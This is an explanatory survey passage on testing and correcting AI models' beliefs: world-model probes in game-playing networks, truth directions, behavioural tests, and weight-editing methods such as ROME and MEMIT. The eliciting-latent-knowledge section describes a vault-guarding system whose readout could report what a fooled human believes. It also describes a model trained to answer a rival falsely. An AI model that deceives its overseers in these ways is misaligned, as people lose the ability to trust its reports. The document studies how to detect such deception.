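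Karvonen then deleted pieces from the network's internal board. He found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five more moves. Without the deletion, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the deletion, 92% were legal. But removing one pawn also disturbed the network's beliefs about the other pawns, which became less distinct in the decoded board.

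The network also represented the players' skill, which isn't visible on the board. A probe could distinguish games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for the random network. Karvonen had the network play the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program, from positions reached by 20 random moves. Adding the direction for high skill to the network's activations raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. He suggests that the random moves make the game look like one between poor players, so the network continues in that style.

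### A board without a rulebook

The board is a state belief, and reading it doesn't show whether the network has a general belief about how discs flip. In 2024, researchers who traced the Othello network's calculations tentatively concluded that it uses many separate rules of thumb. For example, when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 are already occupied, one unit pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply anywhere else on the board, and it gives the wrong result if B4 or C4 is "mine", in which case later layers have to fix it. On this account, there is no single place to correct the network's belief about flipping.

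Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, cite that work as showing that the Othello world model is fragmented. Their own experiments cast doubt on whether chess networks use the boards that probes decode. They trained 24 networks and played them against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke illegal replies. One opponent chose the moves that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. If the networks relied on that board, this should have been an effective attack, but it was sometimes weaker than letting the network choose both sides' moves. For networks trained on the largest datasets, more than four in five of the illegal moves this opponent provoked were also illegal on the decoded board.

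Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their networks. This may not contradict Karvonen's findings, because Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, while Karvonen's were most accurate at layer 12 of 16. A network might use the board in its middle layers and make little use of what remains of it in the last layer. Karvonen also changed the activations, which is a more direct test of whether a network uses the board than provoking mistakes.

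### Looking for truth in language models

A language model's activations might encode whether a sentence is true. To test this, researchers feed the model sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", record the activations at the final full stop, and train a linear probe to separate the true sentences from the false ones. They call the direction the probe finds a "truth direction".

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* made the best-known case for such directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) credits it with evidence that the directions carry over to new topics and sentence structures. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction from the average false sentence to the average true one worked as well as a trained classifier, and that pushing activations along it affected the model's output.

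These probes need someone to label the sentences first. Collin Burns and colleagues avoided this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took yes-or-no questions and wrote two versions of each, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". Exactly one version is true, though the method is never told which. Contrast-consistent search, as they called it, looks for a direction whose probabilities fit that pattern by minimizing

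$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term rules out the trivial solution of giving 0.5 to everything. Before the search, the researchers subtract each group's average activations so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

Truth fits the pattern, but so can other properties, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "most Westerners believe this". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that once the yes-or-no difference is removed, the search tends to find the most prominent remaining feature, which may not be knowledge.

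### Where truth directions fail

Herrmann and Levinstein had already shown that some truth probes fail on negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues studied when this happens, using four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They report scores as AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

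In a Llama model with eight billion weights, a probe trained on sentences without "not" was nearly perfect on similar sentences from the fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it scored close to 0 on negated sentences, because it had picked up surface features that correlate with truth only in sentences without "not". By the middle layers, the same training produced a probe that handled both kinds of sentence, so at least some failures on negation come from probing too early a layer.

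Other failures persist in later layers. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on these, while one trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. The model therefore represented some of the information, but along a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed its truth direction, which ended up almost at right angles to the direction found without the question.

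When a probe fails on new sentences, the fault may lie in the probe or in the model. To find out which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered simple statements and trained new probes on the altered versions. They added typos, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. Probes of a Llama model scored at least 0.96 on the original statements. Scores dropped as the wording became less like ordinary text, even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Some alterations may have made the sentences harder to understand, but the results suggest that how well a model separates true from false depends partly on familiar wording.

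Evidence from medicine is somewhat more encouraging. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing how formally a question was worded left the truth direction largely intact. Negation and switching to questions from a different medical exam still caused failures.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by proposing that models have some truth directions that apply broadly and others that are specific to a subject or kind of truth. The broad directions can help detect falsehoods, but the specific ones worked better for changing what the model did. The paper suggests this may be because a probe builds the broad direction by adding up specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output. If so, a direction that detects falsehoods well could still work poorly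 for correcting a belief.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Human labels cause a deeper problem when a model has information that people lack. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described this problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and is good at predicting what the vault's camera will show. Its owners train a readout to determine from the system's activations whether the diamond is still there, using cases where they are confident of the answer.

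Two different readouts would pass this training. One translates what the system represents about the diamond, and the other works out what a person watching the camera would believe. They give the same answers until a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The first readout then reports that the diamond is gone, and the second that it is safe. More labelled examples don't help if the same trick fools the people labelling them, and neither does testing on held-out examples, since people label those too. Training might even favour the second readout if the system already models people well and its own categories are hard to translate.

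Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small version of the problem in which the true answer was known. The prompt gave a language model a secret, either 0 or 1, which it had to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reward training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial in the test. Jayabahu then trained a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true answer was always the one the task called for. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, and a reader could easily have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth.

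But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe had tracked something closer to the prescribed answer, which its training didn't distinguish from the truth. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. The prompt stated the secret, so the successful probes may have found a retained copy of the text rather than anything like a belief.

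Jayabahu's remedy was to include correctly labelled cases where the truth differs from the prescribed answer. The owners of the vault can't do this, because they don't know which of their labels are wrong. Contrast-consistent search doesn't solve the problem either, because what a person would believe usually fits the pattern it searches for too.

### Could the whole world model be readable at once?

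A more ambitious proposal is to work out how the system stores all its beliefs, rather than looking for them one at a time. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that this may be possible in very capable systems. If people could read such a system's whole world model, they could find the diamond in it instead of guessing from the camera.

The essay's main argument is about planning. A general planner needs access to everything the system has learned, because almost any fact can turn out to matter to almost any goal. For example, a system that plays chess and argues with people can keep a separate world model for each task if the tasks are unrelated. But if it argues with its chess opponent during a game, the argument may reveal how the opponent thinks, and losing the game may change the opponent's mood. The system then has to use information from each task in the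 other. According to the essay, this need should lead to a single store of knowledge in a consistent format, because many parts of the system have to use it. Researchers who worked out the format could then read everything in the store, even if they still couldn't read the system's plans and goals.

The essay acknowledges that current models don't seem to have such a unified store. When researchers edit a fact in a language model's weights, related facts often fail to change. The essay suggests that the store may exist but not have been found yet, or that it may appear only in more capable systems. The Othello network's patchwork of rules is also consistent with scattered knowledge, but that network only has to output legal moves, so it has little need for a general planner.

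*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tests this more directly by training single networks on two versions of Othello at once. When the versions had different rules, the network mostly used one representation of the board for both. Directions learned from one game could edit the board representation in the other almost as well as directions learned from that other game. This is the kind of common format the essay predicts.

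The researchers also trained a network on two games with identical rules but different names for the squares. This time the directions for the same square in the two games were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means identical, so the network in effect had two copies of the board. A single rotation aligned the two copies, raising the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions. The copies therefore shared a structure, but an edit made in one copy's directions would probably not change the other. The researchers could find the rotation because they had matching games in both vocabularies. Nobody knows how many copies of a concept a large language model has or which ones to match.

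Even if a model kept its beliefs in a single, organized store, it might use categories that people don't have. The essay's answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world makes certain concepts efficient, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. The Othello work gives this mixed support. "Mine" and "yours" are ordinary human concepts, but researchers didn't try them first. Until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels, the network seemed to represent the board only vaguely when tested with linear probes. If a network used a category that no person had thought of, probes for the nearest human concept could give the same middling scores, and researchers wouldn't know what other labels to try.

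## Can a model's beliefs be recovered from its predictions and choices?

Probing requires access to a model's activations and a good guess about the categories the model uses. Testers can avoid both by studying behaviour. They can give a model the start of a sequence and record which continuations it treats as possible, or offer an agent two goals and record which one it pursues. Predictions show whether a model tracks the state of its world. Choices can also show roughly what probabilities an agent acts on, if the agent is competent and the tester knows what it is trying to achieve.

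### States as sets of possible futures

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. It starts in cell 1 and can step left (L) or right (R), but not left from cell 1 or right from cell 4. The corridor is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A language model sees only strings of legal moves, such as RRLR, and learns to predict the next letter without being told about the cells.

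The histories R and RRL both end in cell 2, so a model that tracks the agent's position must allow the same continuations after both. R ends in cell 2 and RR in cell 3, so some continuations are possible after only one of them. For example, continuing with RR leads from cell 2 to cell 4 but runs into the wall from cell 3.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this. In the smallest automaton that fits a set of sequences, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations can follow them. So a tester can check whether a model tracks the state without looking inside the model.

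The continuations have to be long enough, though. A test of single moves can't tell cells 2 and 3 apart, because L and R are both legal in each. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how misleading such a test can be, using a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the game and picks columns at random will name a legal move in more than 99% of states. So a model can predict legal next moves almost perfectly without having nearly the right world model, even though perfect prediction would prove that it had the right one.

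### Two measures of a hidden map

To score a model, Vafa and colleagues take two histories, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which lead to states $q_1$ and $q_2$. They write $L(q)$ for the continuations that are possible from state $q$ and $L^m(s)$ for those the model accepts after history $s$. In their main tests, a model accepts a continuation if it assigns every step a probability above 0.01.

The boundary $B$ between two states contains the continuations that are possible from $q_1$ but fail at their last step from $q_2$. For cells 2 and 3, it includes RR and also RLRR. The model has a boundary of its own, $B^m$, defined in the same way by what it accepts. Two fractions compare them:

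$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B^m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences between two states that the model captures, and precision is the share of the differences the model shows between them that are real. The researchers measure "distinction" by averaging each over pairs of different states.

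To measure "compression", the researchers use two histories that lead to the same state and so allow the same continuations. The model scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 if it accepts any continuation after only one. A model that treated all histories alike would score perfectly on compression but have zero distinction recall, so they need both measures.

### Directions without a map

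Vafa and colleagues tried the measures on networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. For each route, the training data contained only an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks.

Both networks scored very well on the usual tests. Almost all the next turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. The first network found the shortest route on 97% of trips it hadn't seen.

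The new measures gave different results. The researchers also tested two Othello networks from Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on random games. For the last column of the table, they replaced one in ten of a network's moves with a random legal move and let the network continue.

| What the network learned from | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid sequences, no detours | Valid sequences, 10% detours |
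|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of valid trips to 69% for the network that had learned shortest routes. It could plan a route from the start but often couldn't recover after a detour. The random-walk network still completed 74% of trips when three in four of its turns were random. Its training may partly explain the difference, since a trip full of detours looks much like a random walk.

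Even the random-walk network didn't have an accurate map. It scored perfectly on compression when the researchers compared single next turns, but only 0.50 when they compared longer continuations. They also drew the map that its directions implied, adding a new street only when a route made no sense without one. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random errors can't explain this, because correct routes with artificial errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

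The same method works on language models if the world is small enough. Vafa and colleagues gave models available in 2024 puzzles about three people in three seats, where the state is the set of seatings that the clues still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it usually accepted some further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These scores are probably too high, because the researchers tried only five further clues for each pair of clue sets.

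### Opponents that look for mistakes

These measures depend on the threshold for accepting a continuation. Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a network chooses. They call a network "sound" if its choice is legal after every legal history. One illegal move proves that a network is unsound, even if the world isn't a finite automaton.

The strongest of their chess opponents looks one move ahead and plays the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound. The ones with the most training data made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. Yet this opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of its games against a network trained to predict the next move in ten million random games.

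A network trained on 16 million human games had a much lower failure rate, just under 40%, when games began with openings from its training data. The rate rose to 86% when Balogh and Jelasity started from positions reached by 30 random moves on each side. They suggest that a network that imitates good players keeps returning to familiar kinds of position, where its knowledge is adequate. Many networks also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, even though the rules don't change at that point.

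Soundness is a limited standard, because a network could meet it by learning only one legal move for each position. And even if no opponent finds a mistake, the network may still make one in a game that nobody tried.

### What a model learns from a few examples

A model could also have a good picture of its world and fail to use it on a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an "inductive bias probe", which measures how a model generalizes from only a little data. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read activations.

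In the corridor, a tester would randomly label each cell 0 or 1 and finetune the model on a few histories, each paired with the label of the cell where it ends. The tester would then ask the model to label other histories, and repeat this with new random labels. If the model tracks which cell each history ends in, it should give R and RRL the same label every time, even when its training examples included only one of them. One score measures how consistently the model gives the same label to histories that end in the same cell, and another measures how well it separates histories that end in different cells.

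Networks trained on Othello games did poorly. For a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the score for matching labels was 0.70 with this training and 0.71 without it. The score for separating different boards was 0.62 with the training and 0.84 without it.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason when they finetuned networks to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the right legal moves. In all five types of network they tested, boards with the same legal next moves were harder to separate than boards with different ones. Telling such boards apart does little to help a network predict the immediate next move, just as telling cell 2 from cell 3 does little to help a model of the corridor.

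This is consistent with the accuracy of the Othello probes described earlier, because a network may not use everything a probe can read. A correction might therefore change the board state that a probe reads but have little effect on how the model handles a new task.

### Kepler or Newton?

For the best-known result in the same 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Johannes Kepler also described orbits accurately, as ellipses, but did not explain them. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had gone further and learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

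Researchers finetuned a network to predict forces and then searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered the correct law every time.

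Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only partly, and without good distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors.

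The network learned different things depending on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse's dimensions less well. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, so accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's description of the orbit as an ellipse over Newton's description in terms of force.

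The original failure was therefore specific to one training set-up rather than general to transformers. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't test whether the network would apply the force to a new problem. Their result also makes it harder to say that there is a single correct world model. An ellipse is a true description of an orbit, so a network that uses one has no false beliefs about anything it was asked to predict, and it would fail only on questions that require knowing the force.

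### Reading probabilities from choices

Since choices alone can't separate beliefs from desires, Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals and assume it is good at achieving them.

Their theorem covers a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then have it open on the next step", or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the depth, $n$. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta = 0$ describes a perfect agent. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

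$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof includes a procedure for finding the estimate. Suppose a stiff door opens with probability 0.3 when the agent pushes it and always swings shut afterwards. The tester asks the agent to step left or right and then push the door ten times. The agent succeeds if it steps left and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it steps right and the door opens more than $k$ times. It can't influence how often the door opens, so it does best by committing to the more likely result, and its first step shows the tester which one that is.

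| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

As the tester raises $k$, the agent's choice switches at 3, and dividing by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. The exact match is partly luck, since any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce a switch at 3. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Stepping left at $k = 2$ would give it only 62% of the best possible chance, so an agent with $\delta$ below 0.38 still has to step right at $k = 2$ and left at $k = 3$.

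For a perfect agent and a true probability of 0.3, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.22 at depth 10 and 0.065 at depth 101. Each push uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the first step adds another. The ten-push test therefore has a depth of 21 and an error of at most about 0.145. A depth of 101 corresponds to 50 pushes.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a door opens once in a hundred pushes, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.014, which is more than the probability itself (0.01). An agent can therefore be competent at goals of that depth without knowing whether the door ever opens, which matters if the rare event is dangerous.

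Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. Even so, as the agents became competent at deeper goals, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell at about the theorem's worst-case rate.

### Why short-sighted agents give so little away

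An agent that cares only about the next step needs much less knowledge. Suppose it wants the door open immediately and can push or kick. If it pushes, the tester learns that it treats pushing as at least as likely to work as kicking. The agent would make the same choice if pushing worked every time, or if it worked one time in a hundred and kicking worked even less often.

Richens and colleagues prove that a perfect short-sighted agent's choices across all its goals are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability. Longer goals reveal more because they combine repeated attempts, and the tester can measure the probability against the number of attempts.

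### Whose world model is it?

In the original theorem, the agent's competence is measured in the real world, so the probabilities the tester recovers are close to the true ones. An agent with a badly false belief about the door would choose the wrong first step for some values of $k$ and so fail to meet the competence assumption, which makes the theorem hard to use for finding false beliefs.

Richens and colleagues point out that we can solve this problem by assuming instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, whether or not that model is right. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model. If the agent believes that the stiff door opens six times in ten, it will switch at $k = 6$ and the tester will get an estimate of 0.6. This assumption is weaker than the axioms Savage needed, because the agent doesn't have to rank every possible act and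 may plan imperfectly.

The result shows that the agent's policy contains the probabilities, but it doesn't show how the agent reaches its choices. The agent might not use anything like a model when it plans.

### Agents that guess or see only part of the world

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The tester looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent's more probable first step changes. This works only if $\delta$ is below one half, since an agent could otherwise toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, rising from about 0.145 to 0.32 for a perfect agent and ten pushes.

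The result holds even for an agent that can't see which state it is in, because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, and it only needs to know which result to bet on. Cifuentes notes that such an agent could achieve its goal without realizing it. If the goals concerned what the agent observes rather than what is true, an agent that observed nothing useful wouldn't need to know anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

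Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are also enough. The tester can ask the agent to choose between one success and a run of failures. If the agent assigns success a probability of 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.240). From these two choices, the tester can infer that the agent's probability is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

### Agents that are good at some things

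The demand for competence at every goal is hard to meet. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any fixed fraction, an imperfect agent that decides using only its current state and goal will fall below that fraction of the best possible success rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound over a long task. An agent that succeeds 95% as often as a perfect agent on one step succeeds only about 8% as often on a task that requires 50 such steps.

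Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$, and raise $r$ until the choice switches. For the stiff door and ten pushes, the choice again switches at 3. Their estimate is $(3 + 0.5)/11$, or about 0.32, and for a perfect agent the error can't exceed $1/22$, or about 0.045. That is less than a third of the earlier bound for the same number of pushes.

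They tried this in a 625-state maze with agents that had explored only part of it. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, an agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops.

The test certifies a transition only if the agent's choices fit the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability or be able to estimate it well. Lu and colleagues also prove that the agent's behaviour can't replace this knowledge. If an agent does badly in the real world, there is another possible world in which the same behaviour would count as competent, so a tester who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether the agent's beliefs are false.

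### Testing a correction

Suppose someone has corrected the agent's belief about the stiff door from 0.6 to 0.3. The betting procedure gives a direct check, since the point at which the agent switches should move from 6 to 3. If the agent says "0.3" when asked but still switches at 6, the correction has changed its answer but not the probability it acts on. The tester can run this check without knowing how often the door really opens, but it then shows only whether the agent has adopted the new number, not whether the number is right. The check also depends on the agent pursuing the goals it receives and choosing sensibly given its beliefs.

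Sequence tests are better suited to beliefs about the current state and the rules. After a correction, a tester can take different histories that end with the door locked and check that the model allows the same moves after each. An adversary can also search for a history after which the model still walks through the door. Both tests require knowing which moves are possible. Without a rulebook, the tester may still know that certain histories are equivalent, such as when they differ only in the order of two unrelated events. Treating equivalent histories differently shows that the model is inconsistent, but a model can treat them alike and still be wrong about all of them.

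The inductive bias probe needs only a candidate world model, which doesn't have to be true. A tester could write one description of the world with the original belief and another with the corrected belief, then see which better predicts how the AI model generalizes from new examples. That would show whether the correction affects later learning. It couldn't show which description is true, and if the AI model uses a third description that nobody has thought of, both will fit badly.

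## Does rewriting a fact in a model's weights correct the belief?

The most direct way to correct a model's belief is to find the weights that hold it and overwrite them. Since 2022, researchers have done this with "locate-and-edit" methods, which trace a fact to a layer of the network and then compute a small change to that layer. The edits are very good at changing the model's response to the targeted sentence, but much worse at changing its responses about what follows from the new fact. Some of their apparent success also comes from lenient tests.

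### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, started from sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes with "Seattle". Each of the model's 48 layers updates every token's activations in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. To find out which of these steps supply "Seattle", the researchers used causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

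1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activations at one token and one layer. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more those activations matter to the answer.

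Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the feed-forward networks' output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the sentence.

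### A layer as a store of keys and values

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng and colleagues built on this finding, treats part of a feed-forward network as a lookup table. The network's second weight matrix, $W$, receives a vector $k$ that encodes the subject (the key) and outputs a vector $v = Wk$ that encodes what the model recalls about it (the value). If the columns of $K$ and $V$ are all the keys and values already stored, ROME assumes that training has made $WK$ as close to $V$ as possible. By the standard least-squares result, this means

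$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

An edit adds a new pair, $k_*$ and $v_*$. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ must return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise disturb the old pairs as little as possible. Adding the constraint $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. The solution is therefore

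$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The change has rank one, so it pushes every output in the same direction, $\Lambda$, by an amount that depends on the key.

A small example with two-number keys shows what $C$ does. Suppose a layer already stores four keys equal to $(1,0)$ and one equal to $(0,1)$, and the new key is $(1,1)$. Without $C$, the output for each old key would shift by half of the change meant for the new one. With $C$, the output for the common key $(1,0)$ shifts by a fifth of that change and the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ by four-fifths, which minimizes the total squared change across the five stored keys. In a real model nobody has a list of all the keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

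To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they first compute a key vector, $k_*$, for the tower's name. They put 50 short random openings before the name, run the model on each, and average the key vectors at the name's last token. They then search for a value vector, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked for the Space Needle's city but leaves its completions of "The Space Needle is a" much as they were, so that the model still treats it as a tower. The search changes only this vector. Finally, they put $k_*$ and $v_*$ into the formula, which alters one matrix in one layer.

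### Editing thousands of facts

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, writes many at once. It no longer requires every new pair to be stored exactly, and looks for the change $\Delta$ that gives the smallest total error over new and old pairs together:

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)K_1^T (C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

$K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, and a scaling factor in $C$ sets how strongly the method protects the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists these as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Making 10,000 edits to GPT-J takes about nine hours.

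Repeated edits still do damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that as edits accumulated in GPT-J, both methods increasingly changed the answers to neighbouring facts. *AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent this by allowing changes only in directions that the protected keys don't use. It takes a sample of keys to preserve, $K_0$, and computes a projection $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the protected outputs exactly as they were:

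$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

If every protected key in the two-number example were $(1,0)$, AlphaEdit could store the new fact through the second number and leave those keys untouched. If the protected keys also included $(0,1)$, no direction would be free for the new fact. Real layers have thousands of directions, but still a finite number, and the guarantee covers only the sampled keys.

### The standard scores

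Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model, using three scores that most later work also uses. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the edited sentence. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded sentences. The neighbourhood score covers similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other buildings in Seattle, and is the share of cases in which the model still gives that answer the higher probability.

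| GPT-2 XL | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Finetuning with limits on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Finetuning either spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects or failed to carry it over to paraphrases, and ROME largely avoided both problems. But these scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so they don't show whether the model would give the new answer in a conversation or what else it now believes. For instance, after an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, which is consistent with the edit but not supported by it.

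### What else has to change

If the Space Needle is in Paris, a model that believes this should answer many other questions differently.

| Question | Before | After | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time zone is the Space Needle in? | Pacific | Central European | Combine the edit with a fact about Paris |
| Which landmarks are near it? | The Museum of Pop Culture | Landmarks in Paris | Combine the edit with facts about Paris |
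| How do I get there from downtown Seattle? | By monorail | By plane | Plan with the new location |
| Which famous tower is in Seattle? | The Space Needle | Some other tower, if any | Apply the edit in reverse |
| How tall is it? | 184 metres | 184 metres | Leave an unrelated fact alone |

Editing a fact with ROME doesn't change the model's answer when the question is reversed. Meng and colleagues report that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. MEMIT has the same limitation.

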